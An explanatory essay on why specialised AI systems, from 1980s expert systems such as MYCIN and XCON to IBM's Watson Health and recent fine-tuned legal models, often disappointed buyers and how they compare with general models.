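# Why specialised AI projects have underdelivered, and how they compare with general models

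## What is a specialised AI system, and what would it mean for one to underdeliver?

A specialised AI system is one built or adapted for a single field or task, such as reading X-rays or reviewing contracts. Developers train general models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on broad data, and people use them for many kinds of work without retraining them. Companies and hospitals have bought specialised systems since the 1980s, when expert systems, which apply if-then rules taken from human specialists, were popular. IBM sold its Watson technology to hospitals in the 2010s, and more recently many companies have offered language models adapted to finance, medicine and law.

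Many of these projects disappointed the people who paid for them, and general models have also overtaken many of the recent ones. These are separate complaints, since a hospital that bought Watson had no strong general model to choose instead. Until a few years ago, specialised AI hardly needed its own name because nearly all commercial AI was specialised. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of how the terms have changed, finds that definitions from 2016 to 2020 mostly describe an AI model as a statistical tool for a specific task, and that general-purpose models appear in later definitions.

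### Five ways to specialise

The oldest way to build a specialised AI system is to write the expertise down by hand. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how a "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules that produced it, and asked the expert what should change. XCON, which turned a computer maker's customer orders into manufacturing configurations, started with 480 such rules.

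A builder can also skip the interviews and train a model on one task's data. This takes a large set of past cases with their correct answers, and training adjusts the model until it reproduces those answers. For example, a model can learn to assign invoices to accounts from thousands of invoices that clerks have already coded. Northeastern University's *Context Matters* (2026) uses this case to show the method's weakness. A model trained only on invoices may learn which account to use for apples and pears but be unable to assign grapes, because it hasn't learned that all three are fruit.

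Language models get that sort of background knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the missing or next word across an enormous amount of text. Domain pretraining means doing this from the start with a large share of text from one field. An early example is BloombergGPT, a financial language model trained on a mixture of financial and general text. *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension* (2023) described this as the intuitive approach and fine-tuning as the cheaper one.

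Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, the base model, and trains it further on examples or graded tasks from the field. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes how the legal-software company built its model Tenet from Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published, so that others can run and retrain it). Harvey trained it on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, each with a short request like one a law partner might make, a folder of client documents, and a marking scheme with about 50 pass-or-fail criteria on average. A second AI model marked the work, and the training adjusted Tenet to produce more of the kind of work that earned higher marks. The training used roughly 150 specialised chips for two months, which is a lot of computing for a legal-software company but little compared with what it takes to train a leading model from scratch.

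The remaining way leaves the model's parameters unchanged and changes the software around it. With retrieval, software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input so it can answer from them. Retrieval is usually one part of a harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, instructions, search and checks. An invoice assistant built this way might find the few past invoices most similar to a new one and show the model how clerks coded them. A company that can use a model only through the seller's interface may have few other options. *Domain Specialization as the Key to Make Large Language Models Disruptive* (2023) sorts the techniques partly by how much access the builder has to the model.

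Commercial products often mix these methods, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a good result. Harvey published figures that separate their effects on one task, searching the documents of a company that is up for sale for legal risks. No off-the-shelf combination of model and harness met more than 43.8% of the marking criteria. Harvey then put a general model, GLM-5.2, into a new harness that let it hand out parts of the reading to subordinate copies, and it scored 46.1%. Fine-tuning the model inside that harness raised the score to 60.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from fine-tuning, at least on Harvey's own test. The proportions may be quite different elsewhere, and readers usually can't work them out from a press release that credits "our legal model".

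### Specialised systems and narrow systems

A narrow system can do little outside one field or task. For example, a program that predicts protein structures takes in a chain of amino acids and returns a shape, but it cannot draft an email. Tenet is specialised but probably not narrow, because Harvey made it by training a comparatively small set of adjustments on top of Kimi K3's original parameters. It should therefore still be able to do most of what Kimi K3 could, including writing code and poetry.

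Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that pretraining gives a model an internal representation of language that is useful for many tasks. Fine-tuning modifies the model without removing that representation, so they still class a general model as general after someone has fine-tuned it to make one kind of prediction. A model built for one task from the start has no comparable representation, and using it for a new task usually means rebuilding it.

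A company that buys a chatbot for one purpose can get other abilities along with it. In January 2024, a customer got the parcel company DPD's service chatbot to write a poem about its own uselessness, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*. Two years later, the restaurant chain Chipotle had a service agent that would answer programming questions until the company blocked off-topic conversations, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026).

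Heavy fine-tuning can, however, cause catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses general abilities as it learns a specialised one. Harvey checked that Tenet had kept its textbook legal knowledge, but published no test of unrelated abilities such as writing poetry.

The boundary between specialised and general AI is a matter of degree, and different bodies draw it in different places. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, cites protein-structure prediction as a standard narrow capability, but also records an objection from the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who replace the two-way split with five levels of generality. The European Commission set out a boundary for legal purposes in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As the law firm Freshfields summarises them, models that only transcribe speech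 or sharpen images fall outside the general-purpose category, while the ability to generate language counts strongly in favour of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, classes models that predict the structure of diverse kinds of molecule as general-purpose, because users can adapt them to a variety of tasks. That is a reasonable choice for a report on risk, but such models are still narrow in the sense that they can't do anything outside their field.

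The distinction matters because it decides what a success is evidence for. When a fine-tuned legal model does well, some of the credit belongs to the general model inside it. When a protein-structure predictor does well, none does. The Northeastern post illustrates how easily this gets lost: its subtitle announces that domain-specific AI outperforms general models, and its text then explains that for hard problems domain-specific AI has to be built on one. (Its author admits that the title is a provocation.)

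### Four yardsticks

People who say a specialised AI system "underdelivered" often don't say what they are comparing it with. It could be what the buyer was promised, the human worker or conventional software the system was meant to replace, a general model available at the same time, or a general model released later.

In an invented example, an insurer buys a system in early 2024 to read claim forms. The vendor promised that it would process 95% of forms without an error, but in use the figure is 91%. On the same forms, the insurer's clerks reach 88% and the best general model on sale that spring reaches 86%. Eighteen months later, a new general model reaches 94%.

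This system missed its target but did better than the clerks and the general model available at the time, and a newer general model has since overtaken it. A newspaper could truthfully report that it fell short and that a chatbot now does the job better, while the vendor could publish an equally true case study in which it outperforms both people and general AI. If the salesman had promised 90%, the same software would have met its target.

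Each comparison answers a different question. The comparison with the promise reflects how the system was sold as much as how well it works. The comparison with the clerks shows whether the insurer was better off with the system, provided the price is counted, since accuracy figures omit it. The general model of the same date shows whether specialising was worthwhile, and the later one shows how long the advantage lasted. If the system had already paid for itself, losing to the later model doesn't make the original purchase a mistake, but it does bear on whether to buy another.

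A failure rate can mislead when it is quoted without saying how it was measured. In the summer of 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots were failing, based on *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025) gives the underlying figures for specialised business systems: 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the 5% is a share of all the organisations, most of which never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about one in four succeeded. To count as a success, a project needed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so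 one that broke even counted as a failure. Wiblin also estimates that the 5% rests on two or three of the 52 companies interviewed. Even a careful paper on the expert-systems boom, Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), repeats the claim that 95% of pilots are failing.

The same NANDA report contains a cleaner comparison, though only an anecdotal one. In a quotation highlighted by the Law Gazette, a corporate lawyer preferred a $20-a-month consumer AI product to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool that her organisation had installed. She was comparing the specialised tool with a general model of the same date, and by that standard it underdelivered, whether or not the vendor kept its promises.

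Even this yardstick moves, because a general model performs differently in different harnesses. Harvey ran several models on a set of simulated legal tasks from the company Mercor, using its own harness in place of Mercor's. Kimi K3, with no fine-tuning at all, rose from 58.8% to 67.5%. Claude Fable 5 also improved, and GPT-5.6 Sol got worse. A vendor that tests its product in a carefully tuned harness against a general model in a plain one can find a lead of several points that owes nothing to the specialised model. (Harvey, to its credit, used Mercor's published scores for the rival models in its main comparison.)

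### Two biases in the record

People remember famous AI failures as AI failures but tend to stop calling the successes AI. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, observed that useful AI programs were absorbed into the trades that used them and "became silent partners alongside other problem-solving approaches" (quoted in Smart People I Know's *What is the AI effect and why should you care?*, 2023). Senator gives the example of rule processing, the core of the expert system, which became a feature of databases from Oracle and other companies, where nobody thinks of it as AI.

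Phillips (1999) made a rough count in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that followed up thirteen AI companies of the 1980s. Three had gone bankrupt, which is probably fewer than a reader who knew the industry only by reputation would have guessed. The other ten survived in some form, several of them selling the same sort of technology as "business rules" or customer-service software, although Phillips concluded that most of the founders' companies never fulfilled their original promise. Any tally of specialised AI that starts from well-remembered names will lean towards failure, and it is hard to say by how much, because the missing successes now go by other names.

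The published evidence on current products leans the other way, because vendors produce so much of it. This is easiest to measure in radiology. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of all 173 AI products on a public register of those certified for sale in Europe as of March 2023. They found none for 34% of the products, down from 64% of 100 products in 2020. But of the 421 studies added since the earlier count, only 188 (45%) were independent of the vendor, and about a quarter went beyond technical performance and accuracy and examined whether the software changed radiologists' judgements, patients' treatment or costs. European law requires clinical evidence before certification, but the public cannot see it.

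A vendor's study can be sound, but companies have much more reason to publish trials that went well than trials that didn't. Harvey wrote the main benchmark it uses to report Tenet's results and trained Tenet on assignments with the same structure, though it kept the test tasks separate. It also let Mercor run the model on 100 tasks that Harvey never saw, which is much better evidence and much rarer.

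People who report failures can also have a commercial interest in doing so. Wiblin notes that the four people behind the NANDA report were all working on AI agent software, and that the report recommends agent software as the solution to the failures it describes.

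## What happened to the expert systems of the 1980s?

Expert systems were the first specialised AI that companies bought in large numbers. They had no general models to compete with, but most of those that anyone followed up were out of use within about five years, including many that worked well.

### How an expert system works

*Computing in the Life Sciences* (2024) describes an expert system as having two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base (or rule base) holds facts and if-then rules about one field. The inference engine is a program that applies those rules to each case. Because the same engine works for any field, vendors could sell it empty, as a "shell", and leave the customer's knowledge engineers to fill it with rules from their interviews.

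Suppose a garage wants a program to help trainees with cars that won't start. After a morning with the head mechanic, the knowledge engineer has three rules:

1. IF the engine does not turn AND the headlights are dim, THEN the battery is flat.
2. IF the battery is flat AND it is more than four years old, THEN replace it.
3. IF the battery is flat AND it is four years old or less, THEN recharge it and test the alternator.

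A car comes in with an engine that does not turn, dim headlights and a six-year-old battery. The trainee types in these three facts, and the inference engine compares them with the IF part of every rule. Only rule 1 matches, so the program adds "the battery is flat" to its list of facts and goes through the rules again. Now rule 2 matches too, and the program recommends a new battery. Rule 3 never applies, because the battery is too old. If the trainee asks why, the program can print rules 1 and 2 and the facts that triggered them. This ability to explain a recommendation was a strength of expert systems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that they did not hallucinate, provided that their facts and rules were correct and the inference engine was sound.

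The next car's headlights are bright, but its engine does not turn. No rule covers bright headlights, so the program gives no advice, although any mechanic would suspect the starter motor. The knowledge engineer comes back and adds a fourth rule: if the engine does not turn and the headlights are bright, replace the starter motor. The next car is an automatic left in Drive, which by design stops the starter from working. The program recommends a new starter motor, so rule 4 needs an exception.

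The program can make a worse mistake in winter. A driver whose starter motor has failed reports dim headlights, which are dim only because they are covered in snow. Rule 1 matches, so the program recommends work on a good battery and gives a plausible explanation. The mechanic never mentioned snow in the interview because any mechanic would know to account for it.

### MYCIN and XCON

Edward Shortliffe began work on MYCIN at Stanford University in 1972. The system had about 500 rules and was meant to help physicians choose antibiotics for bacterial infections, particularly meningitis. Its engine worked backwards from a possible conclusion, prompting the physician for the facts that would confirm it or rule it out.

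In 1979 a Stanford team published a test in which eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing which came from MYCIN and which from doctors. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for each of the five Stanford faculty members in the test. Ten patients are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the faculty, but it did at least as well as they did.

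No hospital ever used MYCIN for routine care. The program asked the physician a long series of questions, first about the patient's age and sex and then about cultures from blood, saliva or urine. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) judges that this rigid exchange made such a system hard to fit into daily work. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, a University of Calgary course text, a clinician who disagreed with MYCIN also had trouble finding the rule responsible, and the researchers built a second expert system, TEIRESIAS, to help. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) recounts that they also had to make the program explain its advice, because physicians ignored recommendations that came without reasons. MYCIN was a research project and nobody had paid for a finished product, so hospitals' failure to adopt it is not quite a broken promise. It does show that matching the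 experts on a test was not enough to get a system used.

XCON, by contrast, was used commercially, to check that each order placed with Digital Equipment Corporation made up a complete computer whose parts would fit together. Customers could choose from a large number of components, so most of the computers the company sold were one of a kind. It had first tried to write a conventional program for the task and failed. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was estimated to be saving the company $25 million a year.

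That savings figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. *A brief history of AI* (2021) reports $40 million over nearly four years, or about $10 million a year, as added revenue rather than savings. The two figures may cover different years and kinds of benefit, and it is unclear whether either is net of running costs. But even the lower figure would pay for many programmers, and XCON was still in commercial use in 1989.

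XCON needed those programmers because its rules kept changing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reported that the system had grown to 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week. New products were one obvious source of change, since a rule about which cabinet takes which disk drive goes out of date when a new cabinet is introduced. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting increasingly hard to change, and Digital was designing a new programming language, RIME, to rewrite it in.

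### What became of the systems in a 1987 catalogue

XCON was well known in the field, which makes it a poor guide to the other expert systems of the 1980s. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) traced by telephone an important subset of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and gathered detailed information on what had happened to each. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive.

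Many of these systems delivered what their buyers had been promised but did not last. According to Gill, the most significant reasons were managerial, rather than a failure to meet technical or economic objectives. Users did not accept the system, or the company could not keep the people who had developed it. Other systems ran into problems when they passed from development to maintenance, or lost support when the organisation's priorities shifted.

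The study's great strength is that the catalogue came out before anyone knew how the systems would turn out. A list compiled afterwards would have favoured famous successes or famous failures. But the catalogue is unlikely to have included projects that died as prototypes, so the survival rate for all the expert systems that companies started was probably well below a third. Companies also discard plenty of ordinary in-house software, and without a comparable figure for that, it is hard to tell how much worse expert systems did.

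The reasons given for abandoning the systems are more doubtful than the outcomes. People gave these reasons several years later, and a developer may well blame management's loss of interest rather than admit that the system wasn't very good.

A case at Mary Kay Cosmetics closely fits Gill's account. The company had to match each new product with packaging that would not discolour it or leak, which took a team from several departments at least six weeks of meetings. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes how graduate students at the University of North Texas built an expert system for the job. The system needed just over 40 rules, though one team member had guessed about 500, and the production version cost $11,000. It cut roughly four weeks from the packaging decision, and no product developed with it had a reported packaging flaw. The team then met only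 to approve the program's decisions.

Then the director of package design, who had championed the system and usually ran it himself, left the company, and nobody replaced him as the system's sponsor. The team found that the system needed new rules, but Mary Kay had trained no one to write them, had let its contact with the university lapse, and had barely involved its own IT department. The team went back to the old meetings.

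Vedder and colleagues blame management for this, and they are probably right, although two of the three worked at the university that built the system and their account of its decline rests on an interview. Other studies from the period are mixed. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) summarises several of them. One, of 130 mostly tiny systems at the chemical company DuPont, found no support for the idea that managerial backing determined success. Another, at an unnamed company, listed financial constraints and too few resources for maintenance among the main causes of failure. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from Gill that cost hardly mattered. A system can meet its economic targets in the year it goes live and still not be worth maintaining five years later, when the person who understood the rules has left.

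### How many were really in use?

Other surveys of the time seem to contradict each other. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* searched the published literature, found records of 440 expert systems in use, and concluded that they had become indispensable tools for effective management. In Britain, Mingers and Adlam (1989) also searched the literature for systems in use but found few reports of any. They rightly added that this did not prove there were none.

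Timing explains part of the difference. Of the publications behind the 440 systems, 97% date from 1986 or later, and many appeared too late for Mingers and Adlam, who published in 1989. Another part depends on what counts as "in use". Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988), in *Expert systems*, an excerpt from a report by the research firm Ovum, warned that as late as mid-1987 banks' "operational" systems had often turned out to be still on trial. When Ovum contacted 29 leading-edge banks in 1988, it found working systems at 19. It studied 12 in more depth, and at least seven of those had gone live within the previous year.

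Some of these systems produced benefits quickly. Security Pacific, a Californian bank, reported that its fraud-detection system had saved $144,000 in potential losses in one weekend, and at Banque Hervet in France a system for small-business loans cut the time to a decision from ten days to an hour and a half. Journals tend to publish results like these. The literature survey gathered 440 such reports, but a published description of a working system does not show that it was still working three years later, so Gill telephoned to find out.

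Another British study suggests that few companies had got far with expert systems. *Expert systems in UK business*, by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, updated a 1984 survey by approaching 15 organisations, five of them suppliers. The most experienced teams had 8 to 12 working applications, and outside the suppliers such teams existed only in giant corporations. A slightly larger group had two to five, and some famous names in the field had yet to deliver one. The sample was small and deliberately favoured companies with experience to share, so British business as a whole was almost certainly further behind. Typical projects were modest, taking three months to two years of one person's work, and the practitioners were very optimistic.

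Their optimism proved misplaced. A decade later, Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney (1997), in *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, surveyed British organisations and found very little use of expert systems, often in routine roles. Gill's findings help reconcile the surveys. Companies built hundreds of working expert systems, mostly in the second half of the 1980s, but a few large firms built many of them, most firms built none, and most of the early systems were gone within five years.

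### Why the rules were hard to write and harder to keep

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, had identified one obstacle as early as 1977. Turning experts' knowledge into rules was slow and expensive, a problem people in the field came to call the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Much of the difficulty is that experts cannot fully explain their judgements. A loan officer may turn down an application because something looks wrong, but be unable to name the rule. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimates that the exchanges between experts and knowledge engineers could take years or even decades.

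Customers noticed how hard it was to get the knowledge that expert systems needed. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a reunion of people who had run the expert-systems companies, Feigenbaum recalls asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take home to the United States. The reply was "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

But the difficulty of extracting tacit knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Nurminen and colleagues describe MATIAS, a system Nokia developed for the Finnish bank OKO to analyse farm loan applications. Most of what it needed was already written down in loan policies and government regulations, so there was little tacit knowledge to extract. Encoding it still took a few thousand rules, and the developers then had the usual difficulty checking that the rules were right and keeping them up to date.

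A second Nokia system, a design aid for radio circuits called RFT, had both problems. The team wanted to collect design rules from experienced engineers so that less experienced ones could use them. Nurminen and colleagues found the prototype relatively easy to build, but updating and maintaining the rules became a problem. This is typical of rule-based software. Each new rule can interact with existing ones, as the garage's fourth rule did for automatic cars, so adding a rule takes more work as the collection grows. Software Memories' *AI memories*, the recollections of a 1980s industry analyst, gives rough numbers: any product could handle tens of rules, a good one could handle hundreds, and thousands were a real test.

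This complicates Gill's distinction between technical and managerial causes. He is partly right to list the handover from development to maintenance among the managerial problems, since a better-run Mary Kay would have trained somebody to add rules. But the need for that person came from the technology. Paul Harmon, who edited a trade newsletter on expert systems, said at the 2018 reunion that human experts go to conferences and read books, while a knowledge base that nobody maintains is out of date within a year or two. Companies managed expert systems badly, but the need for constant updates also meant that the systems required unusually good management.

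Expert systems were also criticised as brittle. They worked well inside the area their rules covered but failed abruptly outside it, often without any sign that they had reached the edge. A human novice who meets an odd case can fall back on general knowledge of the world, which expert systems lacked. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* adds that common sense turned out to be intertwined with specialist knowledge, so developers could not avoid the need for it by staying within their field.

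Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, drew the logical conclusion and set out to write the common sense down. He began the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. The idea was to encode by hand the enormous number of things that everybody knows, once, so that later expert systems could all fall back on them. He and his colleagues kept at it for decades and wrote millions of statements. The company he founded to continue the work, Cycorp, found some customers, but Cyc never became the shared foundation that other developers built on. It is fair to say that Lenat had met the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck at its widest, in a field with no boundary. (Cyc later figured in a debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how AI would develop, and Richard Sutton's essay on the "bitter lesson" makes the wider case against building human knowledge into AI by hand.)

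### What the systems lost to

The companies that sold expert-system tools declined faster than the systems themselves. Ovum reported in 1988 that the four American start-ups that had led the industry were all losing money and cutting staff. So was Symbolics, which made expensive workstations for the programming language Lisp and had been the largest company in AI. Gill puts the eventual market at about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted.

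High prices contributed to the decline. Vendors had assumed that big companies would pay $50,000 a copy for a tool that served one person, but by 1987 products costing $3,000 to $10,000 were outselling the expensive ones. Brad Allen of Inference, a leading vendor, recalled at the reunion that the company was taking in a million dollars a month soon after its product shipped, but that this was an illusion because the buyers were all early adopters, many with government money. After trying the product, they decided it was too expensive or chose to do the work in-house.

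The veterans did not agree on the deeper cause. Harmon thought the demand had never existed, since a simpler type of system was enough in most cases. Lenat thought the tools were too hard to use, and remembered customers switching off the advanced features of one of the best of them. Feigenbaum blamed the quality of the executives (IntelliCorp went through five chief executives), and his colleague Peter Friedland thought most venture-backed companies vanish within ten years whatever they sell. The moderator, Burton Grad, replied that many early database companies also disappeared, yet the database market became enormous and the expert-systems market did not. That points to a problem with the product, and the most likely one is the cost of keeping rules current, although poor management and inflated prices must have made matters worse.

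Expert systems gave way mostly to ordinary software on ordinary computers. Harmon's newsletter, Expert Systems Strategies, reported in its review of 1989 that the makers of Lisp machines and most tool vendors were struggling, while IBM, Digital and Sun were selling plenty of conventional hardware to companies that used expert systems. Vendors rewrote their tools in C, a standard programming language, to make them work with customers' existing programs.

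Nurminen and colleagues followed eight expert systems that they had helped to build at Nokia between 1986 and 1990, all of which had seen long use. By 2002 three were certainly still in use, two possibly were, and three had stopped. One of the three that stopped, which configured telephone exchanges, had handled several hundred deliveries and ended because the fixed-exchange business shrank. In two of the eight systems, other features outlasted the automatic reasoning. Engineers kept RFT's graphical editor for circuit diagrams after its automatic design rules proved too inflexible. Users of Nokia Planner, a project-management tool, mostly ignored its automatic scheduler and moved tasks around by hand.

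The rule-based software that survived was no longer called an expert system. Neuron Data, whose software the students had used for Mary Kay, became Blaze Software and sold technology for personalising web sites. When two other makers of expert-system shells, Aion and AICorp, merged to form Trinzic, the press release did not mention expert systems.

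## Why did Watson Health fail?

The best-known specialised AI project of the 2010s was IBM's attempt to turn Watson, a computer that had won a television quiz, into an adviser on cancer treatment. It led to two products that people often confuse. MD Anderson Cancer Center spent about $62 million on the Oncology Expert Advisor, which never went into clinical use. Watson for Oncology, which IBM trained with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, did reach hospitals, mostly in Asia, but nobody showed that it improved patients' health. IBM sold much of its Watson Health division in 2022.

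### How Watson played Jeopardy!

In February 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Contestants buzz in to answer general-knowledge clues, and a wrong answer costs them money, so a good player has to judge how sure to be before buzzing. Watson had no internet connection and worked from a store of encyclopaedias, news articles and other text. It handled each clue in four steps:

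1. It analysed the clue to work out what sort of thing the answer was, such as a person, a city or a film.
2. It searched its text and listed possible answers, often hundreds of them.
3. It looked up further passages about each candidate, and more than a hundred small scoring programs rated the match. One might check that the candidate was the right sort of thing, and another that the dates fitted.
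4. A statistical model combined the scores into a single confidence figure. IBM had set the weight of each score by training the model on thousands of old clues. If the best candidate's confidence was high enough, Watson buzzed.

Watson's most famous mistake illustrates the method. A clue under the heading "U.S. Cities" described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. It treated the heading as weak evidence, because *Jeopardy!* headings often describe the answers only loosely. Its confidence was so low that it would normally not have answered, but everybody has to answer in the final round.

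Watson's method depends on text that contains the answer and on many old questions with undisputed answers, and *Jeopardy!* provided both. People almost immediately hoped it would work in medicine too. Science-Based Medicine mentions a headline saying that the future of health care could be "elementary with Watson".

### Why choosing a cancer treatment is a different problem

An oncologist's question comes with a patient's medical record, which is much messier than a quiz clue. In *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American reprinted, Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, said that doctors use acronyms and shorthand, make errors and write in different styles. She said her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to extract useful information from their notes.

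The right answer is often in dispute as well. STAT's reporters watched three Memorial Sloan Kettering oncologists teach Watson about bladder cancer. Watson shows its top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and treatments it advises against in red, so the doctors had to assign a colour to every option. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, removing the bladder is seldom a cure, and the evidence for more chemotherapy with radiation was also thin. One of the doctors pointed out that not every decision has a randomised trial to support it, but they still chose a colour for each option.

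An archive of old cases would not have settled which cancer treatment works better. A record shows which treatment a patient had and perhaps how long they lived, but not how long they would have lived on another one. Doctors also tend to give harsher treatments to fitter patients, which can make those treatments look better than they are. The builders can look up the answer to a quiz clue, but comparing two cancer treatments can take a trial lasting years.

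Even answers that doctors agree on go out of date. Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead Watson trainer, told STAT that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week, after one conference presentation. His team then had to feed Watson new literature and new cases. "It's been a struggle to update, I'll be honest," he said. Digital had a similar problem maintaining XCON's rules.

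### MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. It wanted a system that would read the medical literature and patients' records and give community oncologists the kind of advice its own specialists would give. At the public launch in October 2013, the hospital demonstrated the system with 25,000 leukaemia cases loaded into it, and an IBM executive said that Watson "learns and grows like humans do" (The Texas Tribune, 2013).

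IBM ended its support in September 2016. The University of Texas, which runs MD Anderson, then published an audit, which the trade magazine CIO quotes at length. The hospital had paid almost $40 million to IBM and more than $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without the approval of the university's board. The auditors examined six contracts, worth $51.4 million, that the hospital had awarded without competition. They found that it had not properly justified two of them, and that it had paid its contractors whether or not they finished the work originally agreed. The university's chancellor replied that goals shift in research and development, but conceded that the records were too incomplete to tell whether the contractors had met the revised goals.

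The project's goals had shifted. It began with myelodysplastic syndrome, a blood disorder, and the hospital added five types of leukaemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later. In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its electronic records system, and nobody adapted the Advisor to the new one. By that September no one had tried it outside MD Anderson, and IBM and the university had agreed that it was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

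The auditors examined contracts and purchasing. They warned that their report "should not be interpreted as an opinion on the scientific basis" of the system, so it can't be cited as proof that Watson's technology did not work. According to MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing, IBM said that the Advisor's recommendations matched the experts' 90% of the time and that the hospital could have deployed it. That may be true, but the 90% figure means little without knowing which cases were tested, because matching experts on routine patients is easy. The contract language about clinical use also suggests that the product was not ready.

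Chin told STAT that the "showstopper" was too little data. Even 10,000 lung-cancer patients were too few to reveal which kinds of patient respond to which drugs, and Watson had no network of hospitals supplying more. She told the auditors that outside hospitals had shown little interest and that security reviews had taken too long. In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a scathing commentary, the industry analyst Dinsmore finds most of these explanations unconvincing. He argues that the team knew from the start how many patients it had, and knew how messy the records were when it asked the university for another $14 million to cover more diseases, having already spent $2.5 million on consultants. Dinsmore blames the leadership, arguing that MD Anderson started with Watson and then looked for something to do with it. He points out that the hospital treated only about 300 cases a year of the disease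 it chose first.

Dinsmore is persuasive about the management, but he dismisses the data problem too quickly. The team could have foreseen the shortage of data, which is a reason to criticise them, but the shortage was still real.

### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology avoided the shortage of data by having doctors supply the answers. A couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided what information Watson needed about a patient and which treatments it should recommend. They entered their recommendations even where there was little evidence, and later sessions reinforced the training with cases. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result a "very unapologetic bias", arguing that a top hospital's experience is the best guide when there are no trials.

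The software also searched the medical literature, but only to find articles that supported a recommendation it had already made. The articles did not always fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast-cancer surgeon, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, although he would normally use the drug only if it had. As evidence, Watson showed him a study of patients whose cancer *had* reached the lymph nodes. It could not explain why it had chosen the drug, whereas MYCIN, forty years earlier, could at least print the rules it had used.

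In practice, Watson for Oncology was closer to an expert system than to the Watson that won Jeopardy!, and it had the same bottleneck as other expert systems. Nearly six years of work by engineers and doctors had covered seven types of cancer. Buyers often did not understand this. A medical director at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of two American hospitals using the product, told patients it was a "worldwide consultation". An IBM sales representative said it could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care, which it could not do.

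IBM specialists and customers found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from Watson while IBM was promoting it around the world, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. The findings were in slides that IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer presented in summer 2017 and that STAT reported on in July 2018. In the most widely repeated example, Watson suggested chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a lung-cancer patient with severe bleeding, although bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding.

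According to the slides, as summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the errors arose because IBM's engineers and the Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors had trained Watson on a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real ones, and on the preferences of a few specialists instead of guidelines. Publicly, however, IBM said that the recommendations drew on data from real patients and that 230 hospitals used the product, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

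The recommendations in the slides harmed no patients, according to *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018). Doctors made the final decisions, and at hospitals with specialists they would have rejected a dangerous suggestion. It is less clear what would have happened at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital, which had no cancer specialists and where doctors followed Watson's advice nearly 100% of the time.

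### Did Watson agree with local doctors?

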